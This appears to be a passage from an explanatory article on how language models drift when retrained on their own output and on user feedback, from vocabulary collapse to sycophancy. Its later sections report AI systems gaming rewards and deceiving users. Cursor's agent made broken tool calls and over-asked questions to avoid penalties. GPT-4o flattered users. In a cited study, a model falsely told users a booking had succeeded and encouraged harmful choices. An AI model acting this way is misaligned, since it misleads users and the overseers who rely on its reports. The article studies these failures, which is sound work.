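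The way a system chooses its words also affects how quickly it degrades. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compares several methods over nine rounds of training on model output alone. Models degraded fastest when they always took the most likely word or used beam search. Among the methods that draw words at random, a temperature of 0.9 led to the most repetitive text, and diversity fell by 70% in both models tested. This is consistent with the two-word example, in which the effect of even a mild temperature compounds.

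However, a single round of training does not always make the output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the output of models trained on sample answers was sometimes less varied than those answers and sometimes more varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

### When users choose what the system learns from

Taori and Hashimoto's theorem assumes that every output the model writes for the dataset stays in it. A system that learns from user reactions keeps some outputs and discards or penalises others, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Taori and Hashimoto leave this kind of selection to future work.

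In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model a system that produces several outputs, from which the user picks one, as people do with Midjourney's four images. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is a score for how much users like it. The next version learns only from the outputs that users picked.

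If users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round of retraining multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r is the output's score, and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), so if one output scores even slightly higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score keeps rising until only the highest-scoring outputs are left. The average rises faster when scores vary more, so the rise slows as the remaining scores become more alike.

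The effect can occur even with few versions to choose from and without a low temperature. Suppose the museum's app runs at a temperature of 1 and shows each visitor two versions of the directions. When one says "gallery" and the other "hall", visitors pick "gallery" 55% of the time. If the engineers train only on the chosen versions, "gallery" rises from 60% to 86% of the output in fourteen rounds. Much the same happens when an app shows one version and keeps only the successful records, if one word succeeds slightly more often.

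If users like two outputs exactly equally, selection should in theory leave their relative shares unchanged, but users may prefer the more usual one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers to which a language model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If users do the same, selection would make likely outputs more common, as a low sampling temperature does.

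Ferbach and colleagues also found that when every round includes real data, the average score still ends up higher than in the real data, but the model can move only a limited distance from that data. Keeping the older outputs may not be enough to preserve the data's spread. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tested this with artificial numerical data and a filter that kept only samples resembling a reference set. Accumulating data preserved the spread of the values without the filter, but with the filter the spread shrank from about 2.0 to 0.24 and small groups in the data became even smaller.

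Later papers relax the assumption that users reliably pick what they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that the model can still converge on users' preferences when some choices are malicious, but only under certain conditions. It also describes attacks that steer the model away from those preferences.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also models changes in users' tastes. After each round, preferences move a little towards the new model's typical output. If the training data consists only of outputs that users picked, the system can settle on any one of the possible outputs. An output that starts with a large enough advantage wins, because users see it so often that they come to prefer it. If every round includes enough fixed reference data, the system reaches the same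 long-run outcome from any starting point.

The two-word example has a similar threshold, even though its users have no preferences. At a temperature of 0.5, with half the training text written by people, "gallery" ends at 90% of the output wherever it starts. When people write only a fifth of the text, the result depends on the starting point. Starting from 60%, "gallery" rises to 99% of the output. But if an accident in an early round leaves it with less than about 47% of the training text, it falls to 3%, even though the people writing that fifth still choose it more often than "hall".

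User selection does not necessarily make the language poorer. Riis shows that a system can settle into a state that preserves richer patterns than unfiltered reuse when the rule for keeping text rewards quality, correctness or novelty. The result depends on whether users notice and reward the detail that would otherwise disappear.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes in unusual detail how one word spread through the company's models. It reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and added "goblin" and "gremlin" to the check because a safety researcher had come across a few instances. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

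Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to earn a higher reward than other outputs for the same task. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as mentions of these creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

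OpenAI describes a loop that could make the tic more common. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often during training, and developers reuse some of those outputs as sample answers for later training, which makes the model still more likely to produce it. A search of the sample answers for GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

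OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

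The reward in this case came from OpenAI's own personality training, not from live user feedback. The case is still relevant to retraining loops because the habit survived the removal of the feature that had encouraged it. The reused outputs are a plausible reason, but OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a model trained without them. The reward training may have caused some of the spread directly, since it had already produced the habit outside the Nerdy personality.

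### "OMG" and "mind blown" in Meta's chat models

Meta trained each version of its AI characters partly on conversations with earlier versions, which is closer to the loop in the museum example. Nie and colleagues report that the models overused stock phrases, including "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%), and repeated the same formulas when refusing requests.

The team used emojis to test whether excited language was increasing because the reward model gave it higher scores. They removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

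Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversations used as prompts. A language model tends to continue in the style of its prompt, and these conversations already contained emojis from earlier turns. The same would apply to "OMG". A phrase can therefore return through the prompts even if the developer never uses an old reply as an example to imitate. Keeping words the system overuses out of its sample answers, or correcting the reward, would not prevent this.

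The team wrote a program that removed or thinned out the repetitive phrases, both in the sample answers and in the prompts for reward training. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%. This is the clearest production result on the problem, because the team measured it in real use after cleaning both sources. However, it doesn't show how much each source contributed, and such a program can only remove phrases that somebody has noticed. The museum's engineers could have it remove "OMG", but they would have no reason to include "gallery", which is correct every time the app uses it.

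## Why task success does not protect descriptive detail

The museum's app can stop saying "hall" without any loss to visitors, but they lose useful information when it stops mentioning the marble horse that marks the right corridor. A label based on task success does not reliably prevent this loss, even though directions that leave out necessary information should fail more often. People are good at making up for missing information, and the label does not record the effort this takes.

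### How vague directions earn a success label

A visitor looking for the map room may be told "Go down the corridor and turn left" instead of "Go past the marble horse and take the second door on the left." She may open the first door, find a room of armour, read the sign on the next door and reach the map room a minute later. She may also ask a guard or follow a school party carrying atlases. Her phone records that she arrived, and the engineers label the directions +1, as they would if she had walked straight there. Kojima and colleagues suspected that players of their card game compensated for missing landmarks in this way.

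This example, with invented figures, shows how little the success label protects detail. Suppose detailed directions succeed 84% of the time and vague ones 80%, and the model starts out giving vague directions 60% of the time. The engineers generate directions at a temperature of 0.5 and train the next model only on those that succeeded.

The temperature raises the share of vague directions to 69.2%. Of 10,000 visitors, 6,923 get vague directions, and 5,538 of them arrive. The other 3,077 get detailed directions, and 2,585 of them arrive. Vague directions make up 68.2% of the successes, so the filter removes one of the about nine percentage points that the temperature added.

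| Round | Vague share of the output | Vague share of the successes | Visitors who arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 68.2% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 80.0% |

By the fourth round, the detailed directions have almost disappeared, but the success rate has fallen by only 1.2 points. With 1,000 visitors a round, chance alone would typically move the rate by about that much, and any unrelated improvement in the app could hide the fall.

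The success label favours detail in this example. At a temperature of 1, the filter would lower the vague share from 60% to 43% over fourteen rounds. This effect is too weak to offset a temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, the vague share would hold at 60% only if vague directions succeeded 56% of the time, two thirds as often as detailed ones.

Failures distinguish vague directions from detailed ones better than successes do. Vague directions succeed only 5% less often (80% against 84%), but they fail 25% more often (20% against 16%). This may be another reason why the card-game system that learned only from positive examples lost its vocabulary faster.

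A label that accounted for effort would also be stronger. Suppose 78% of visitors with detailed directions walk straight to the map room, but only 39% of those with vague directions do. If the engineers kept only the direct walks, the share of vague directions would fall from 69.2% to 52.9% in the first round.

### When the user's route becomes the plan

The card game's labelling rules may have given vague instructions a further advantage. The rules counted any walk as a positive example if the player answered yes to both questions afterwards, and many walks satisfy a vague instruction. This is an inference from the rules, and Kojima and colleagues did not test it.

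Suppose the museum adopts these rules and gives 100 visitors vague directions and another 100 detailed ones. Every visitor who arrives answers yes twice and supplies two positive examples, one for the plan and one for the route walked. Of the 20 who get lost with vague directions, 10 find another room that fits the description, answer yes twice, and supply one positive example each. Of the 16 who get lost with detailed directions, only 2 make this mistake, because the others notice that they never passed a marble horse.

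Vague directions then yield 2 × 80 + 10 = 170 positive examples, and detailed ones yield 2 × 84 + 2 = 170, so detail loses its small advantage. Detailed directions also yield more negative examples, 14 against 10, because the detail lets visitors see that something is wrong.

The rule may also affect successful walks. If a visitor opens three doors before finding the map room, the route has three stops, but training pairs it with a sentence that mentions none of them. A model could learn from such pairs that it does not need to describe a route's turns and stops.

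There is some weak evidence that this effect matters little. In the variant that judged instructions by task completion alone, a misunderstood instruction became only a negative example, yet Kojima and colleagues do not report that this variant lost vocabulary unusually slowly. However, it still used the walked path as a positive example when the player succeeded, so it does not isolate the effect of relabelling.

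### Shorter language can be better language

A fall in length or vocabulary does not show that anything is wrong, because people also shorten their descriptions and often communicate better as a result. Psychologists study this shortening with reference games, in which one person describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from several others. In a repeated game, the same pair returns to the same pictures.

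*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who needed 54 words and six turns to settle on one figure. They needed 11 words by the third trial and four by the sixth. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a description, "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", that is shortened to "martini". Once the first description has established how both partners see the figure, one word is enough to recall it.

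*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) explains such changes as the result of partners trying to minimise their joint effort. The speaker has to produce a description, and the listener has to work out what it refers to. Shortening the description reduces their joint effort if it saves the speaker more work than it adds for the listener.

People can use fewer words without becoming less accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, analyse recordings of ten pairs of students who matched pictures of dogs and baskets. The pairs used about half as many words in the second round as in the first, and every pair matched every picture correctly in all four rounds. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) also reports that descriptions became shorter as success rose, in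 games that involved identifying words instead of pictures.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to shorten their descriptions as people do. One copy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model described an image, and another tried to pick it out of four. Each game had 20 turns, so every image came up five times, and both models could see the earlier turns. At each turn the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions. Training favoured the shortest one that led the listener to the right image over any that were longer or failed.

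The researchers then had people play the listener. Over a game with photographs, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter while its partners' success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition of an image, people also responded faster to this model than to one trained for success alone, so the shorter messages did not simply give them more to work out.

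Training for success alone produced higher accuracy but much longer messages, which grew by a further 7% over the game. Training for brevity alone shortened the messages, but accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance in a test with another model as the listener.

The result for success alone is the opposite of that in the card game, where instructions became shorter. One likely reason is that a listener who gets a single guess cannot keep searching until the right picture turns up, so missing detail is more likely to cause a failure that is recorded in the label. The training also differed, as Vaduguru and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and directly compared successes with failures, which avoids much of the pull towards wordings the model already tends to produce. Allowing only one guess does not always prevent such losses, though, since vocabulary still shrank in Gul and Artzi's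 picture game.

Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that efficient communication is not sufficient. A model that recommends a product could persuade a customer quickly by leaving out important facts about it. This would achieve the model's goal but leave the customer poorly informed.

### A new user as the test

People shorten their descriptions by relying on history they share with a listener, and they know which listeners share it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds with someone who had not heard the earlier descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues recount that the speakers returned to longer descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners misunderstood only about 2.3% of the descriptions over the whole experiment.

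Retraining does not make this distinction, because it changes how the model writes for everyone. Unless the museum's app can identify new visitors, it will give the same brief directions to a member on her fiftieth visit and a tourist on his first. Evaluators can therefore tell harmless shortening from lost detail by checking whether new users, with no shared history, succeed with no more effort.

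The museum would randomly give some first-time visitors the short directions and others fuller ones. It would record arrivals, time taken, wrong doors opened and requests for help. If the group with short directions does as well on all of these, the missing words were unnecessary. If that group arrives as often but opens more wrong doors, the app has given them extra work that the success label does not record. If first-time visitors struggle with the short directions while regular visitors do well, the app has developed a shorthand that only regulars understand.

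Experiments with outsiders show that conventions can cause such a gap. In a 1989 study by Schober and Clark, which Wang and colleagues summarise, people in the conversation matched the pictures almost perfectly. People who listened to recordings from the beginning reached about 90% accuracy by the fourth round. Those who started listening in the third round were only 68–73% accurate, even though they could pause the recording.

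But shorthand is often easier to understand than this suggests. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed outsiders single exchanges from the first and last rounds of earlier games and asked them to pick the picture being described from a set of 12. In the first experiment, the outsiders were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. Descriptions from the last round were somewhat harder to understand, although this difference was clear only in a second experiment. Accuracy depended more on which picture was being described than on the round.

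The number of words in a description made no clear difference to how well outsiders did in the first experiment and only a slight one in the second. Similarity to the descriptions other groups had used helped them much more. A short description can therefore be clear if it draws on associations that most people share, and an operator who tracks only length can't tell whether it does. Boyce and colleagues also found that outsiders did better when they saw a group's descriptions in their original order. A tester who shows people a series of the system's outputs may therefore be teaching them the shorthand.

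The new user should be a person. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model described artificial flags in one to five words, and a listener tried to pick the described flag out of ten. A GPT listener outperformed the 15 human participants in all three conditions, including when the speaker used ordinary language.

Kojima and colleagues did not compare new and experienced players on their last model. The average distance between planned and walked paths fell by about half, which counts against the idea that players had to wander more over time. But that average includes instructions that players failed to carry out, which became much rarer. Measuring the distance for successful instructions alone, by type of plan, would show whether success began to require more searching.

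### Learning from where a listener looks

A developer can also try to reward the process of understanding, as Wright and Suhr (2026) do with eye movements in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*. If a listener hears "the man in the pink shirt" and looks at the right man on the word "pink", that word helped identify him, and a further mention of his grey trousers probably adds nothing.

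They began with Molmo, an open model with seven billion parameters that can interpret pictures. They trained one copy, the simulated listener, on nearly 17,000 recordings of people's gaze as they listened to descriptions written by others. After each word, it predicts where a person would look. A second copy, the speaker, sees a photograph with a box around the target and writes a description of it. The listener's predicted gaze determines the speaker's reward.

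The researchers tried four ways of calculating it. One rewards the whole description if the gaze lands on the target at any point. Another gives each word its own reward,

rₜ = (d(gₜ₋₁, b) − d(gₜ, b)) / d(g₀, b)

where gₜ is the point of gaze after word t, b is the box around the target, and d is the distance between them. A word earns a positive reward if it brings the gaze closer to the target and a negative one if it leads the gaze away. For comparison, the researchers also trained a speaker on the outcome alone, with an ordinary copy of Molmo that pointed to an object after reading the whole description.

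People then listened to descriptions of 800 targets and clicked on what they thought each description meant. Three people judged each one, and it counted as a success if at least two clicked on the target.

| Source of the description | Success | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Trained on the outcome | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Trained on gaze reaching the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
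| Trained on gaze moving closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

According to the paper's summary, gaze training cut descriptions to as few as 4.0 words and raised success to as much as 80.0%. But these figures come from two different speakers. The four-word speaker was about as successful as the original model, though listeners found the target three seconds sooner. Training on the outcome gave the highest success of any model but lengthened the descriptions, as it did for Vaduguru and colleagues.

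Much of that extra length was padding. In a sample of 50 descriptions, Molmo used an average of 13.35 unnecessary words before training and 15.01 after training on the outcome. With the reward for moving closer, the average fell to 3.26, but more of the descriptions became ambiguous. For a bowl of sauce in one photograph, a person wrote "bowl on bottom left", while the model trained with this reward wrote only "Bottom-left".

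The speaker trained on gaze moving closer did not add detail where it was needed. People used 1.4 words on average in the test set where the target was the only object of its kind, and 5.0 in the one where similar objects were also present. The speaker used 3.9 and 3.6. With similar objects present, listeners succeeded 64.3% of the time with its descriptions, compared with 74.7% for the speaker trained on the outcome and 84.8% for people's descriptions. One possible cause is that every gaze recording in the training data came from a listener who had found the target, so the simulated listener had no examples of people misled by a description.

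It is also unclear how much the gaze signal adds beyond simpler methods. In tests with a model as the listener, Wright and Suhr added a small penalty for each word to the outcome reward. Descriptions shrank from 19.7 to 9.5 words, while success barely changed, from 61.9% to 61.1%. The gaze-trained speaker that did best on the researchers' combined measure of success and length reached 54.2% success with 5.2 words. It scored 0.81 on that measure, only slightly better than the 0.83 of the speaker trained with the word penalty (lower is better).

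Ordinary training on about 88 human-written descriptions did better than any of the gaze rewards, with 60.3% success in 3.3 words. Adding gaze training afterwards made the results worse. The human-written descriptions had an advantage because two of the four test sets came from the same collection as they did. But the result suggests that a small amount of human text can teach a model how much detail to give. The gains from gaze also did not fully carry over to two other models, which the researchers attribute to settings they chose for Molmo.

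### Learning from a reader's answers

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tested communicative success as a reward for longer texts. They were interested in how children acquire language and hoped the reward would improve a model's grammar. In their summarisation game, a small speaker model summarises a passage, and a fixed listener model answers a question about the passage using only the summary. The closer the answer is to the correct one, the higher the speaker's reward.

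A speaker could do well by copying out the whole passage, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) · (match between the answers) − λ · (summary length / passage length)

The setting λ determines how much brevity counts. In a second version, the penalty depended on how improbable the summary was under the listener model, compared with the passage. Long texts score badly on this measure, but so do short ones that leave out words the listener model predicts.

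Without a penalty, the speaker's reward rose during training, and its summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to more than 70%. They also became more like the original text, though the speaker never learned to copy it in full. The extra text was not always informative. One summary stated three times that a NASA spacecraft began photographing the Apollo landing sites in 2008, although the passage gave the year as 2009, and still earned a reward of 0.60.

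With λ at 0.5 or more, the length penalty pushed both the reward and the length below their starting levels. The summaries kept nouns and numbers but dropped words such as "the" and "of". One summary of the Apollo passage was just "(31 mi) above the Moon." The penalty based on improbability caused much less of this, and the reward did not fall below its starting level until λ reached 0.9.

Neither penalty improved the speaker's grammar. The models were small and trained for only 240 steps, so longer training might produce a different result. But an earlier test by Stöpler and colleagues suggests why the reward did little to protect function words. When they deleted all the most common words from complete passages, the listener's answers became only slightly worse. The listener could fill the gaps, much as the museum's visitors can find a room without hearing about the horse.

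## Learning to earn approval or avoid penalties

Readers give a vague summary more credit than it deserves when they fill in its gaps, and training can also make a system better at earning undeserved credit. Suppose a visitor asks the museum's app, "The map room is upstairs, isn't it?" when the room is on the ground floor. If the app agrees, she may give it a thumbs-up before she discovers the mistake. If the model agrees with mistaken visitors even occasionally, training on their thumbs-ups will make it agree more often, even if it has no plan to please them.

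### How optimisation finds the gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that a reward model predicts people will prefer. It usually also limits how far the model can move from its starting point. In the ideal case, this training gives each answer the probability

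π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the user's message, y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer, and r is its reward. Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the starting model.

Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user, where r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization pressure. This amounts to comparing average rewards when the pressure is light, but a few very high rewards can outweigh all the others when it is heavy.

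Suppose the app initially agrees with mistaken visitors 20% of the time. Each correction earns a reward of 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers earn 0, and the tenth earns 3 because it is especially warm and confident. The average reward for agreeing is therefore only 0.3.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers that agree with the mistake | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 0.86 |
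| 0.5 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 21% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 58% | 2.13 |
| 3 | 91% | 2.82 |

A developer who stopped at 0.5 would conclude that the reward discourages agreement. With more pressure, the warm answers, rare at first, come to dominate, and the reward keeps rising while the advice gets worse.

Choosing the best-scoring of several candidate answers has a similar effect, because the choice depends more on the highest rewards as the number of candidates grows. Shapira and colleagues also show that the shift is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood, since training then has little to amplify. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

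Pressure can also build up over many rounds of retraining. In Ferbach and colleagues' idealised selection process, t rounds have the same effect as the formula above with β equal to t. Small changes to the model in each round can therefore still add up to the result in the last row of the table if the reward keeps the same fault.

### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions at Cursor

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. In each retraining cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from people's use of the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version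 of the model that is being updated.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. They describe two ways the model earned a better reward without doing better work.

The first arose because Cursor originally discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Since these calls never brought a negative reward, the model began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail.

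Suppose a success earns +1, a failure −1, and a broken call 0. On a task where the model fails nine times out of ten, a valid attempt earns −0.8 on average. Training therefore makes valid attempts less likely on that task and can make broken calls more likely. On a task where the model succeeds nine times out of ten, a valid attempt earns +0.8 on average, so training does not have this effect. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but these rewards would produce the same pattern without any intention.

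Cursor's developers deliberately set a reward of zero for showing no suggestion in the Tab feature. In Composer, they created a zero reward by accident when they discarded broken tool calls while cleaning the data. Cursor fixed this by keeping those calls and labelling them as negative examples.

The second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, which the company doesn't explain, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Otherwise, the rate would have kept falling steeply. Meta had found the opposite bias in its predictor of thumbs-ups, which undervalued clarifying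 questions.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, where every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a loophole. But they argue it is also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and notice when it isn't, so each attempt at reward hacking "essentially becomes a bug report".

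This is a reasonable argument for programming, where users can often see that the agent has not edited a file, but users' reactions did not correct either fault on their own. Cursor was discarding the records that contained the broken calls, and it found the excessive questions by monitoring a metric that its reward did not protect. The argument also depends on users recognising and disliking bad results. Kongsilp's simulated airline customers approved of failures more often than successes because they could not see the booking database. At OpenAI, users could read the full output, and many still preferred the worse version.

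### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts this exchange in a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

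OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other changes. OpenAI tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own.

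A combination of changes can fail even if each change passes when tested alone. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's total reward by 0.5, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.2. With any one change, flattery still lowers the total by 0.3, but with all three it raises the total by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

#### What OpenAI attributed to user feedback

OpenAI published two accounts within a few days of each other, with different emphases. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also says that OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so the new part was the additional reward signal.

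In the second, more cautious account, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the effects worse, but the company had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither they nor OpenAI describes a comparison with the same update trained without the new signal. User feedback therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

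#### What the tests showed

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Four employees told the Times that people preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

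The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as training did. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. If flattery improves the ratings during training, it should improve them in the test too. With more participants, the test would only have measured the preference for flattery more precisely.

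#### The rollback

Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This sequence partly supports Cursor's argument, since real users exposed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed. But the previous version, known as GG, had the problem too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG had stayed in use for about a month, which suggests that users are better at exposing blatant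 flattery than mild flattery.

A reward can favour agreement even when the ratings come from an automated judge instead of users who like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested scoring guides that a language model had written for values such as supportiveness and courtesy. When the guides described these values as validating users or avoiding conflict with them, reinforcement learning could amplify this into sycophancy.

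### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

The main reward for Meta's AI characters came from models trained on paid annotators' preferences, so version 12 failed for a different reason. Before a release, the team measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's. Successful versions typically won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors trying out the characters.

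In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Unlike the warm answers in the table for the museum's app, which did please visitors, the replies that received high scores here did not engage people more.

Their tests of the reward models show how easily this could happen. A model trained on preferences collected up to October 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the November batch correctly 55.7% of the time for recorded conversations and 51.0% for conversations the annotators held themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Training on November's data as well raised these figures to 72.5% and 62.8%. A reward model can therefore be poor at predicting preferences in new conversations until the team updates it.

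Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions, and the team responded by changing its annotation guidelines and training data. But emojis alone cannot explain the failure, because version 11 had also used them heavily and its engagement depth rose by 18.2%.

The team now treats a very high win rate, or a large difference between the two win rates, as a sign of overfitting. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, and engagement improved again. However, the limit is based largely on one failure, and a version could also win more than 65% of comparisons because it is much better. The difference between the two win rates is stronger evidence of overfitting, since a real improvement should not make the replies look worse on internal traffic.

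Both Meta and OpenAI ran A/B tests, but only Meta's detected the problem. Meta's users engaged less with the replies that its reward model had overrated, whereas OpenAI's users liked the flattery and kept returning. An A/B test that measures engagement can detect when a reward model predicts engagement wrongly, but not when a system increases engagement in a way that is bad for people.

Engagement is itself a proxy for benefit. Someone may talk to a character longer because it is good company or because they are struggling to stop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. A developer therefore cannot assume that people's lives improve when they use a chatbot more.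 The finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who are already unhappy may use a chatbot more.

### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model could learn to behave badly only with users who reward it for doing so.

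The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, Llama talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, the system tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the system admitted the error. After training, the system often told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details without mentioning the error, or tried to discourage the user from taking the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

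In a second setting, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement, which the system learned to give. In a third, users were undecided about a harmful action, and the system learned to leave out the risks when advising them. A fourth involved political questions, and the system learned to agree with even extreme opinions. Much of this behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all cases.

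#### Why two per cent was enough

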